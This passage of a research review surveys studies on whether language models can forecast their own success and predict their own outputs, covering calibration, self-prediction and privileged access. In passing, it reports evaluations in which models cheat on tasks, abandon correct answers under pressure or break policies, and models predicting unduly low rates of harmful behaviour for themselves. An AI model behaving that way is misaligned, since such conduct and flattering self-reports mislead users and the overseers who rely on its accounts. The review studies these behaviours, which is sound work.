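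Near the boundary, chance accounts for a much larger share of the variance in outcomes. If true success rates are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, differences between tasks explain only about 1% of that variance. Almost all of the worsening in advance forecasters' scores on these tasks is therefore unavoidable.

Once an attempt is finished, chance no longer limits how well its success can be predicted. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines how certain models were of each token as they reasoned. One measure of this certainty distinguished right from wrong reasoning with an AUROC of 0.801 across different questions but only 0.583 within the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also found a sharp drop when it compared reasoning on the same question. These results come from measurements of the reasoning, not from stated forecasts,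 but they suggest that right and wrong attempts at the same question are hard to tell apart even after they are finished.

### Standard and hard tasks

*Beyond Confidence*, a May 2026 study by Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, covers more models and more kinds of task than Hathidara's experiment, but it sorts tasks by difficulty more crudely. It tested 12 models on questions from 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. The study labelled tasks from BIG-Bench, an older collection of varied tests, as Standard, and tasks from benchmarks that are difficult for current models as Hard. These labels didn't depend on each model's success rate, so some Hard questions must be far beyond a given model and others well within its reach.

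After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on confidence, three scales related to competence (effort, understanding and ability) and three related to feelings or motives (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals). Because the model gave these ratings after answering, they don't directly test its forecasts.

Overall, difficulty had no significant effect on how well the ratings predicted failure. The kind of task mattered more. Failures were easier to predict on factual recall than on multi-step reasoning, and on tasks with objective answers than on matters of judgement. Among reasoning tasks alone, however, failures were more predictable on the easier tasks.

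The result for reasoning tasks is consistent with forecasts getting worse towards the boundary, but there are other explanations. Predictability here means AUROC, which can fall on a hard reasoning test just because the test has fewer questions that a model nearly always gets right. Differences in the mix of questions could also hide a real decline in the overall results, which show no effect.

The evidence on calibration is more consistent. Larger models' confidence was closer to their accuracy on Standard tasks, but even large models remained much too confident on Hard tasks.

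### Why ratings of effort predicted failure better

Effort was the most useful single rating in most comparisons, where high effort was treated as a sign of likely failure. On the Hard tasks, the best rating for each model had an AUROC about 7 points higher than confidence for proprietary models and 9 points higher for open ones. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates these gains somewhat, but effort and ability ranked first too often to be explained by chance.

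A likely reason is that asking about effort directs the model to what the task demands. A long chain of reasoning has more places to go wrong, so an estimate of the work involved helps predict failure. In recall tasks, though, failing to remember a fact takes no more effort than remembering it. This difference would explain why effort predicted failure best on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability more often did best on recall.

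Effort ratings also seem to reflect how well a model's ability matches the task. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same questions, while confidence changed less consistently with size. The ratings still predicted failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for the length of the question and answer, and mostly still did after they controlled for an outside estimate of difficulty.

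Effort ratings were also the least over-optimistic, though this result depends on how one converts them to probabilities. A model that rated every task near the middle of the scale would not seem very over-optimistic, even if its ratings were unrelated to its success. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that such mid-scale ratings explained why some emotional ratings appeared well calibrated. They can't fully explain the result for effort, because effort ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other rating did.

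A further experiment tested whether these judgements help when models make them before answering. Six models could skip Hard questions. In some conditions, they first assessed their confidence, their effort, or their confidence, effort and ability together. The table gives the percentage of answered questions they got right.

| Model | Must answer | May skip | Confidence first | Effort first | All three first |
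|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Claude and DeepSeek benefited most from reflection, though Claude was still wrong on most of the questions it chose to answer. The F1 score measures how well a model chose what to skip, combining the share of skipped questions it would have got wrong with the share of its potential errors that it skipped. Claude's F1 rose from 0.32 with no reflection to 0.59 with reflection on effort. DeepSeek's F1 was lower with all three ratings (0.48) than with effort alone (0.55), but its accuracy was higher, so reflection may have improved its answers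 as well as its choice of what to skip.

Gemini's F1 never exceeded 0.07. Its ratings before answering helped predict which questions it would get wrong, especially when it reflected on effort and ability, but it rarely acted on them. The open models in the table, apart from DeepSeek, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Forecasts against measured success rates

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The study asked three models to read descriptions of 189 command-line tasks and estimate their probability of success before starting work. It averaged five forecasts per task and had each model attempt each task 32 times. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Tmax-9B (a version of Qwen trained further for this kind of work) and the much larger GLM-5.2.

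All three models were overconfident. On the easier benchmark, TBLite, the average forecast exceeded the success rate by 13 points for GLM, 22 for Tmax and 38 for Qwen. On the harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. Success rates fell by about 10, 24 and 20 points between the benchmarks, so the forecasts must have fallen nearly as far, which shows that they reflected most of the added difficulty.

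With 32 attempts per task, we can put limits on how much chance contributed to their Brier scores. Qwen succeeded in 42% of attempts on TBLite and solved 85% of the tasks at least once, so its success rate on those tasks averaged 49%. Chance would contribute most if Qwen had the same success rate on all of them, in which case it would add 0.85 × 0.49 × 0.51, or 0.21. General overconfidence adds the square of the overconfidence gap (0.38², or 0.14). The rest of the score must come from errors that vary from task to task.

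| Model, on TBLite | Brier score | Chance, at most | General optimism | Errors that vary by task, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Tmax-9B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

(The last row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) Chance may account for up to about 70% of the score for GLM, but no more than about half for Qwen. Even if corrected for general optimism, all three models' forecasts would typically be wrong by at least 20 points on a given task. The real error is probably larger, since success rates surely differ among the tasks a model can solve.

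Two of the tasks show how uneven these errors can be. Qwen forecast an 18% chance of solving one task and solved it in 1 of 32 attempts. It forecast 88% for another and failed all 32 times. GLM also forecast 88% for that second task, and solved it 26 times. These examples may not be typical, because Suvarna and colleagues chose them as illustrations. But a constant overestimate of ability couldn't explain both of Qwen's forecasts, since the first is about two logits too high and the second is more than four.

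Training can remove some of the errors that vary by task. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, changed how much evidence a model had for the same question, which can make a hopeless question easy. For example, a patient who has been tired for two months may seem short of iron until further blood tests point to coeliac disease. The researchers sampled several answers with each set of evidence and trained the model to predict, before answering, how often it would be right.

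On hospital cases, Kimi K2.6's stated forecasts had a Brier score of 0.131 and an AUROC of 0.69. After training, a confidence taken from the model's internal probabilities scored 0.105 and 0.84. The part of the Brier score due to chance was the same before and after, so the whole improvement came from removing avoidable error. Rescaling the untrained version of this internal confidence left its AUROC at 0.69, so training must have improved the model's ability to tell the cases apart, as well as lowering its confidence.

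### Errors at the extremes and in the middle

The clearest evidence of how error changes with difficulty comes from a test with known probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Life tables give the true probability for any guess, so chance doesn't affect the measured error.

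When the guess had to be within a year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability averaged 10%. With a 20-year margin, average confidence was 81% and the true probability averaged 92%. If confidence changes steadily between these points, the two would match at about 66%. Average error would then be largest on nearly hopeless questions and small near 66%, rather than peaking at the boundary.

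The five reasoning models did much better than the other six. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence falls in step with rising difficulty and 1 means that it doesn't change at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored almost exactly 1. The test is unusual, though, because the margin of error makes the difficulty obvious and the uncertainty comes from human lifespans. To predict whether it can repair a program, a model has to judge its own ability, which this test hardly requires.

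### Which error pattern fits

The evidence fits general optimism, which would inflate forecasts most on hopeless tasks, better than misjudged ability, which would inflate them most near the boundary. Forecasts also change too little with difficulty. Overconfidence was greatest for the guesses about lifespans that were least likely to be right, and it was slightly higher on the harder set of command-line tasks than on the easier one. The command-line result alone is weak support, because a model that overestimated its ability by a fixed amount could also show gaps of roughly that size once its results are averaged over easy and hard tasks.

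Some evidence instead suggests that models may make their worst forecasts near the boundary, because they can identify hopeless tasks but can't rank the rest by difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of questions from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They recognised the very hardest as hard, but below that level their ratings had little connection with how often they succeeded. Hathidara's trained agents likewise learned to recognise tasks they would fail.

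Forecasts score worse near the boundary, but nobody has shown that models estimate their success rates less accurately there. For forecasts made before an attempt, chance explains nearly all of the decline in how well they rank tasks with similar success rates. Chance also keeps their Brier scores high, even when they match the true success rates. Average overconfidence seems no greater near the boundary than on harder tasks, and often smaller. A small average could still hide large overestimates and underestimates that cancel out, and the command-line study found such errors to be common in at least part of the difficulty range.

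If researchers use the same attempts to sort tasks by success rate and to measure forecast error, the group with no recorded successes will include tasks that the model can sometimes solve, which makes its forecasts there look worse than they are. Shi and Assunção avoided a similar problem in their study of repairs by using half of each model's attempts to choose and the other half to measure. Suvarna and colleagues already have a forecast and 32 attempts for every model and task, so they could run this test without collecting new data.

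## Predicting properties of one's own outputs

A model that forecasts its success has to estimate both what it will do and whether that will be correct. Several researchers have tested the first part separately by asking a model to predict a feature of its answer, such as the second word, the option it would choose or the conclusion it would reach after reasoning. They then give the model the original prompt in a fresh session and check the prediction against its actual answer, so they don't need an answer key.

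These experiments are also the main test of *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that a model can use but that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. An accurate self-prediction doesn't establish privileged access, since an outside observer might have predicted the same thing. Researchers therefore usually have a second model predict the first one's outputs and check which model predicts them more accurately.

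### Training models to predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded each model's response to short prompts, such as a list of animals to continue or a multiple-choice question. They then asked the model hypothetical questions about its response to the same prompts, such as whether it would be an even number, what its second character would be, or whether it would favour the option that makes more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

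Before fine-tuning (further training), the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On types of prompt left out of the fine-tuning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could make that gain by learning patterns from the examples, so the researchers trained other models on the same examples. Llama predicted its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted them with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own responses, and Llama scored 36.6% on them. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being a better predictor in general. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at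 about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered. They did not train it further at self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

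They suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the method failed on longer answers. When asked to name the main character of a story they would write, or to say whether their film review would be positive, the models generally couldn't beat the rule of always guessing the most common answer. Such features can depend on many words that the model hasn't yet produced.

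Models also had no advantage in predicting some of their own short answers. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted Llama's reaction slightly better, at 76.5%. The training did not consistently improve performance on broader tests of self-knowledge.

### What would count as privileged access

GPT-4o might predict Llama's outputs badly only because the two models are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair test needs a second model nearly identical to the first. If the second model predicts the first model's outputs as well as the first model does, then the first model's access to itself gives it no advantage.

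Researchers tested 21 open models, including copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they computed which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. A second experiment did the same with pairs of possible next words. They then compared each model's stated preferences with its own probabilities and with those of other models.

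The stated preferences matched the probabilities only weakly. In the grammar experiment, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. The match tended to be closer when models A and B were more alike, but using the same model for both gave no extra gain.

This result doesn't refute the earlier one, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and the models in *Looking Inward* were poor at self-prediction before fine-tuning. Their questions also elicit a judgement about English more than a prediction about the model itself. A model can answer them well from its knowledge of grammar, even if its answer doesn't match its own probabilities. The objection about similarity remains unanswered, since nobody has repeated the fine-tuning experiment using outside predictors nearly identical to the model being predicted.

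Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard. A model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They compare a model that fails this standard to a patient who wakes up and correctly reports a fever from a thermometer reading taken during sleep, since anyone else could have read the thermometer.

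One experiment tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could tell if their temperature, the setting that controls randomness, had been high or low when they wrote a sentence. The models did no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on another model's. Their answers depended mostly on the instructions they had received. They nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence.

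Applied strictly, this standard might also exclude the success in *Looking Inward*, which Song, Lederman and colleagues cite as evidence of privileged access. An outsider can find the second character of Llama's response by running Llama on the prompt, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction. On long tasks, however, a forecast takes seconds and an attempt may take hours. If a model could forecast its own long attempts better than an equally informed outsider, it would meet the strict standard and its forecasts would be useful, but self-prediction has so far failed on long outputs.

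Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation would involve privileged access, but reserve "introspection" for models that represent their own internal states as well as using them. Every model uses its internal states to judge whether a review is favourable, and nobody calls that introspection. This further condition matters little to someone deciding whether to trust a forecast, because a prediction that beats any outsider's is valuable however the model makes it.

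### Self-prediction without special training

In *Me, Myself, and π* (March 2026), Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues reported a self-prediction advantage in models that had not been fine-tuned for self-prediction. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 796 items from four tasks.

| Task | Lowest and highest model score |
|---|---|
| Predict a particular word of the answer to an open question | 38% and 60% |
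| Predict the choice between two actions after reasoning about a dilemma | 54% and 70% |
| Identify which of several similar prompts produced a text | 36% and 61% |
| Write clues from which a fresh copy can guess a secret word | 91% and 99% |

Models generally predicted their own answers better than other models did (p = 0.021). This is a weaker test than the one in *Looking Inward*, because the other models were not trained on the target's answers. Similarity could also explain the result. A model that ignored the word "you" and guessed whichever answer seemed most natural would still predict itself best, because the same network produces the guess and the answer.

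The dilemmas come closest to the kind of forecast a user would want, because the model must predict where a long chain of reasoning will end. Naphade and colleagues asked for three sets of probabilities for the two actions: an immediate judgement, a prediction of what the model would conclude after reasoning, and the actual conclusion. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its conclusions than its immediate judgements were. The researchers infer that the model already has access to its later decision.

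A more cautious answer could produce the same result. Naphade and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises giving a very low probability to an option that ends up with a substantial one. Suppose a model's immediate judgement is 95% to 5% and its judgement after reasoning is 70% to 30%. The divergence is 0.32. A prediction of 50% to 50%, which contains no information about the decision, has a divergence of only 0.08. Being told to predict the result of careful reasoning may simply make the model hedge, or consider the dilemma more broadly. Their analysis of Qwen3-32B fits the second possibility, as the prediction prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text.

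Other comparisons between models have had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) replaced each model's explanation of its answer with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer, and found that the original was more helpful for predicting the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their response. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. They also tested whether Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had privileged access to their own behaviour, and found that a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model did.

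*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions but isn't universal or reliable. Even the positive results mostly concern a single response to a single prompt.

### Predicting how often a behaviour occurs

A true success rate describes many attempts, so a model's predictions of how often it does something are more relevant to self-forecasts than its predictions of a single word of its output. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested such predictions in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine evaluations of behaviour, including giving in to pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking company policies. They tested nine models, running three (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for twelve configurations in total.

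Each evaluation has many conditions. In the evaluation of giving in to pressure, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means the predictions don't track differences between conditions and 1 means they track them perfectly.

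| Information provided | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about capable AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. The last column averages several models' answers, which removes some of the noise and gives it an unfair advantage. A cleaner comparison took the answers each model gave when shown the exact questions, and correlated them with its own behaviour (0.27) and with every other model's (0.25). When a model was shown its own past results, the correlation was 0.19, while a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record.

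A null result would mean little if all models behaved alike, but on two τ²-bench evaluations of agents, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model. On both, asking a model about itself predicted its behavior better than asking it about AI agents in general, by about 0.20. However, other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior at least as well, so this isn't good evidence of self-knowledge.

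On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description did predict a rate 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This optimism differs from overestimating success, but it also makes the model look better than it is.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models improved on the kind of prediction they were trained on, but the gains didn't transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model to report a feature of one response because the computation that produces the response already contains that feature, but no single computation contains a rate across many situations. This explanation would reconcile their result with *Looking Inward*. It would also suggest that models will have difficulty forecasting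 their success over repeated long attempts.

### Prompts with nearly tied answers

When a model predicts its own outputs, the borderline cases are prompts on which its possible answers are almost equally likely. If the model samples its answers at random and the most likely one has a probability of 52%, no forecaster can predict the answer correctly more than 52% of the time. At temperature 0, the model should always give the most likely answer, which removes that limit. The forecaster then has to detect a small difference in probability, which a slight change of wording might reverse.

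When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, a feature of its answer may still be predictable. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, so the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. If a model were split evenly between "cat" and "bat", its answer couldn't be predicted better than chance, but the second letter would always be "a".

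Models often favor one answer to an open question, so ties between answers are less common than one might expect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model opinion questions in various personas, repeating each of 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times. For 57 of them, the model gave the same answer every time. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, so an outsider could usually predict that answer without special access to the model.

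Models can disagree with each other without any one of them being close to a tie. When asked to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight of its runs, while most models favored cheddar. Naphade and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which three judge models disagreed, but each judge may have strongly favored one option, so this filter doesn't identify dilemmas on which a single model is nearly tied.

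None of these studies reports how a model's accuracy at predicting its own word or choice varies with how nearly tied its answers are. Song and colleagues could do so for their pairs of sentences and words, since they measured the difference in probability for every pair. The closest result in *Looking Inward* is a comparison of predicted and actual frequencies over 20 samples per prompt. For the second letter of an animal's name, the average gap for Llama fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after self-prediction training, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour. The training examples contained only the model's single most likely answer, so Llama's information about the alternatives must have come from somewhere else. But the improvement was unclear for some other features, and an average over all frequencies doesn't isolate the near-ties.

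*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) does sort predictions by how mixed a model's behaviour is, but it studies refusals of harmful requests. Models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in three wordings, and then answered in a fresh session. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Wordings refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
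|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| One of three | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Two of three | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| All | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

Accuracy fell sharply on mixed requests for three of the models, but much of the fall was unavoidable for a forecaster who knows only the request. Always predicting the more common outcome for each request would score 100% on consistent requests and 67% on mixed ones. GPT-5.2 scored about 67% on mixed requests. The Claude models scored higher, which suggests that they could partly tell which wording they would refuse, but the evidence is weak because each had only 32 to 38 mixed requests.

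Gondil also concludes that truly ambiguous requests are rare, because almost none had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But three answers can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The model also answered each wording only once, so a request with mixed results may be one where the model consistently refuses some wordings and consistently complies with others, without being close to evenly split on any of them.

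### Why forecasting success is a different problem

A model can know which answer it will give without knowing whether that answer is correct. If it is certain to choose option B on an exam question, it can predict that choice perfectly, but its success rate is 100% if B is right and 0% if B is wrong. Binder and colleagues point out that the features in their experiments were simple functions of the answer, whereas correctness depends on a fact about the world that the model can't access directly. They asked models "Would your answer to this question be correct?" and list correctness among the properties that models generally failed to predict.

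Being near the boundary between two outputs is also different from being near the boundary between success and failure. If a coding agent is equally likely to produce either of two fixes, it will always succeed if both work and always fail if neither does. Its success is uncertain only if some of its likely outputs are right and others are wrong. A model might still be able to use how concentrated its possible answers are to help predict its success, as Binder and colleagues suggest, but this will mislead it whenever it is consistently wrong.

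The reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely tell good patches from bad, even though they read the finished patches and didn't have to predict them. Better self-prediction might therefore do little to improve forecasts on long coding tasks.

Some forecasts of success require hardly any self-knowledge. One of the nine evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves* measured how a model's accuracy varies between exam subjects. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Other models' measured accuracy correlated with the model's own at 0.83. The model's predictions about itself correlated with its actual accuracy at 0.43 when it saw the exact questions, and its predictions about AI agents in general did so at 0.40.

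## Whether forecasts draw on self-knowledge or on general signs of difficulty

A model could forecast its success from signs of its own ability, such as how readily it recalls the relevant fact. It could also judge how hard the question looks in general, as a teacher can pick out the difficult problems on an exam without knowing who will take it. The second method works well because mostly the same things are hard for different models, as the exam-subject results in *Strangers to Themselves* showed. A fairly accurate forecast could therefore come from either method. The same is true of effort ratings, since a task can look laborious regardless of who does it.

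Forecasts based on self-knowledge nearly match those based on general signs of difficulty when tasks are very easy or very hard. Suppose two models are equally strong overall, but each task suits one of them better, so that model's margin is one logit above the pair's average and the other model's is one logit below. If the average margin is four logits, the models succeed 99% and 95% of the time. A forecaster who knows only how hard the task is for models in general predicts 98% for both and is off by three points at most. If the average margin is zero, the models succeed 73% and 27% of the time, and the same forecaster predicts 50% for both and is off by 23 points each time.

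Tasks that one of two models solves and the other fails are best for distinguishing these methods. A forecaster who relies on general difficulty gives both models the same forecast on each task, but every success for one is a failure for the other. If the forecaster's AUROC on these tasks is 0.6 for the first model, it must be 0.4 for the second, so the average is always exactly 0.5. To average above 0.5, a forecaster needs to know something about the particular model. That knowledge needn't come from privileged access, since an outsider might have a record showing that the model is weak at chemistry.

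### Do models share one scale of difficulty?

If models judge questions by their apparent difficulty, different models should be confident about the same questions. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tests this with the *tetrachoric correlation*, which estimates how strongly two models' underlying signals are correlated, assuming that each yes-or-no answer comes from a continuous signal crossing a threshold. If one factor dominates the correlations, the models share a scale of difficulty and differ mainly in how hard a question must look before they answer no.

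In *LLM Metacognition*, the company Pareto reports an analysis of 19 models using the same method. Each model predicted whether it could correctly answer questions from SQuAD, a reading test, without the passages that contain the answers. One factor explained 55% of the variance in these predictions. A second explained 30%, but Pareto found a similar factor after scrambling the questions, so the second factor probably comes from the method. Models with higher average confidence were not significantly more accurate.

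A shared factor is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it may seem, because the models get many of the same questions right. Their confidence would largely agree even if each model knew exactly which questions it would get right. Pareto also adjusted the internal activity of another model, Mistral-7B, along a single direction and matched each of the 19 models' answers about 80% of the time. But always answering yes would match a model that says yes to 80% of questions just as often.

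In at least one of its tests, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found no single scale of difficulty shared across models, and the models differed in which problems they expected to solve. These differences would count as self-knowledge only if they matched differences in which problems the models then solved.

### Acting on confidence without stating it

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, using their choices instead of stated probabilities. The method adapts experiments in which psychologists test whether animals can sense their own uncertainty by letting them skip difficult trials. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on 50 earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. The questions covered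 graduate-level science and obscure facts, in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

Ackerman compared each decision with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. The analysis controlled for signs of difficulty that anyone could see, including the topic, the length of the question and, for the science questions, a human difficulty rating. For some models, it also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The partial correlation was at most 0.3, where 1 would mean that the model kept exactly the questions it could answer. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the remaining variation in a model's decisions.

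Correctness is only a rough measure of confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. For models that report probabilities for their answers, Ackerman also measured how evenly the model had spread its probability over the multiple-choice options in the earlier test. That spread predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

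Visible signs of difficulty often predicted models' decisions to delegate questions at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the signs that significantly predicted delegation were misleading, and led models to delegate the kinds of questions they were good at. A model that judged only by its own chances of success wouldn't do this. Several models, for example, were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

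The low correlations have other causes too. Some models, especially OpenAI's, tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. When models answered instead of delegating, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they gave in the earlier test, so their confidence may also have changed. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual ones.

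The remaining correlation may not reflect self-knowledge. Most of the controls describe the question or how hard people would find it, which may differ from how hard language models find it. A model that has learned what is difficult for language models in general could therefore still show a positive correlation. Adding other models' results on the same questions as a control would test this. Ackerman also notes that training may have taught some models which kinds of questions they are bad at, but considers this unlikely to explain success on obscure facts.

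In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer was wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have, after allowing for changes that a neutral prompt also produced. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both question sets in a way that simpler strategies, such as choosing at random, couldn't explain. They weren't the models that delegated best, which supports the distinction between a model knowing what it will answer and knowing whether that answer will be right.

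### Outside forecasts for the same model

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, compared a model's forecasts of its own success with other models' forecasts for it. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for the probability that it would solve each competition mathematics problem in one attempt, and told it not to work on the solution. They then asked Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B how likely gpt-oss-120b was to solve the same problems. Every prompt included the problem's official difficulty tier, from 1 to 10. The table also includes a separate test in which Gemma forecast its own success on 833 problems spread more evenly over the tiers.

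| Forecaster | Forecast for | AUROC of forecasts | AUROC of difficulty tier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Itself | 0.859 | 0.773 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120b | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-3-27B | gpt-oss-120b | 0.768 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Itself | 0.787 | 0.765 |

The outside models ranked the problems about as well as the tier given in their prompts did, so their forecasts added almost no information beyond the tier, whereas gpt-oss-120b's forecasts of its own success added a good deal. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that gpt-oss-120b has information about itself that other models lack.

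Differences in mathematical skill could also explain the result. If gpt-oss-120b is better at mathematics than the two outside models, it may be better at judging how hard a problem is for anyone. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask it to forecast the other models' success too, a two-way check like the one Binder and colleagues used. Gemma's self-forecasts were barely better than the tier, so not every model has a large advantage.

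Missing forecasts make the comparison less certain. gpt-oss-120b gave a usable forecast of its own success on only 329 of the 423 test problems, while the outside models gave a forecast for every problem. In 72 cases, it reached its 256-token limit before giving a number. Yang and colleagues found that it often started solving similar problems instead of forecasting. On some of the easier problems, it may have got far enough to base its forecast on a partial solution. The tier alone had nearly the same AUROC on the 329 problems as on all 423, so leaving out the missing cases probably didn't make the problems much easier to rank. But those cases may have been the ones where the model was least able to forecast.

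The forecasts also followed the tiers closely. In tier 5, the average forecast was 48% and the model solved 51% of the problems. In tier 7, the figures were 37% and 13%. Measuring AUROC within tier 5 would show how much information the forecasts contain beyond the tier label, since the model solved about half of these problems and they all have the same label. Yang and colleagues don't report this figure.

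When gpt-oss-120b judged its finished answers, its AUROC was 0.88 on the mathematics problems but only 0.58 and 0.61 on two sets of biology questions, which had no difficulty labels. The missing labels may explain part of the drop, but Gemma-4-31B reached 0.86 on one of the biology sets without them.

Yang and colleagues also used the advance forecasts to decide when gpt-oss-120b should correct its own work. When the model kept its first answer if the forecast was at least 70%, it solved 78.0% of the problems with an average of 45,000 tokens. When it self-corrected on every problem, it solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so using the forecasts saved only about 5% of the tokens. The missing forecasts limited the savings because the model also self-corrected in those cases.

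### Signals inside the network

A model may hold information about its chances that its stated forecast doesn't reflect. Researchers look for such information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the model's internal activity. If they record the activity after the model has read a question but before it has written anything, the probe can't benefit from a partial solution.

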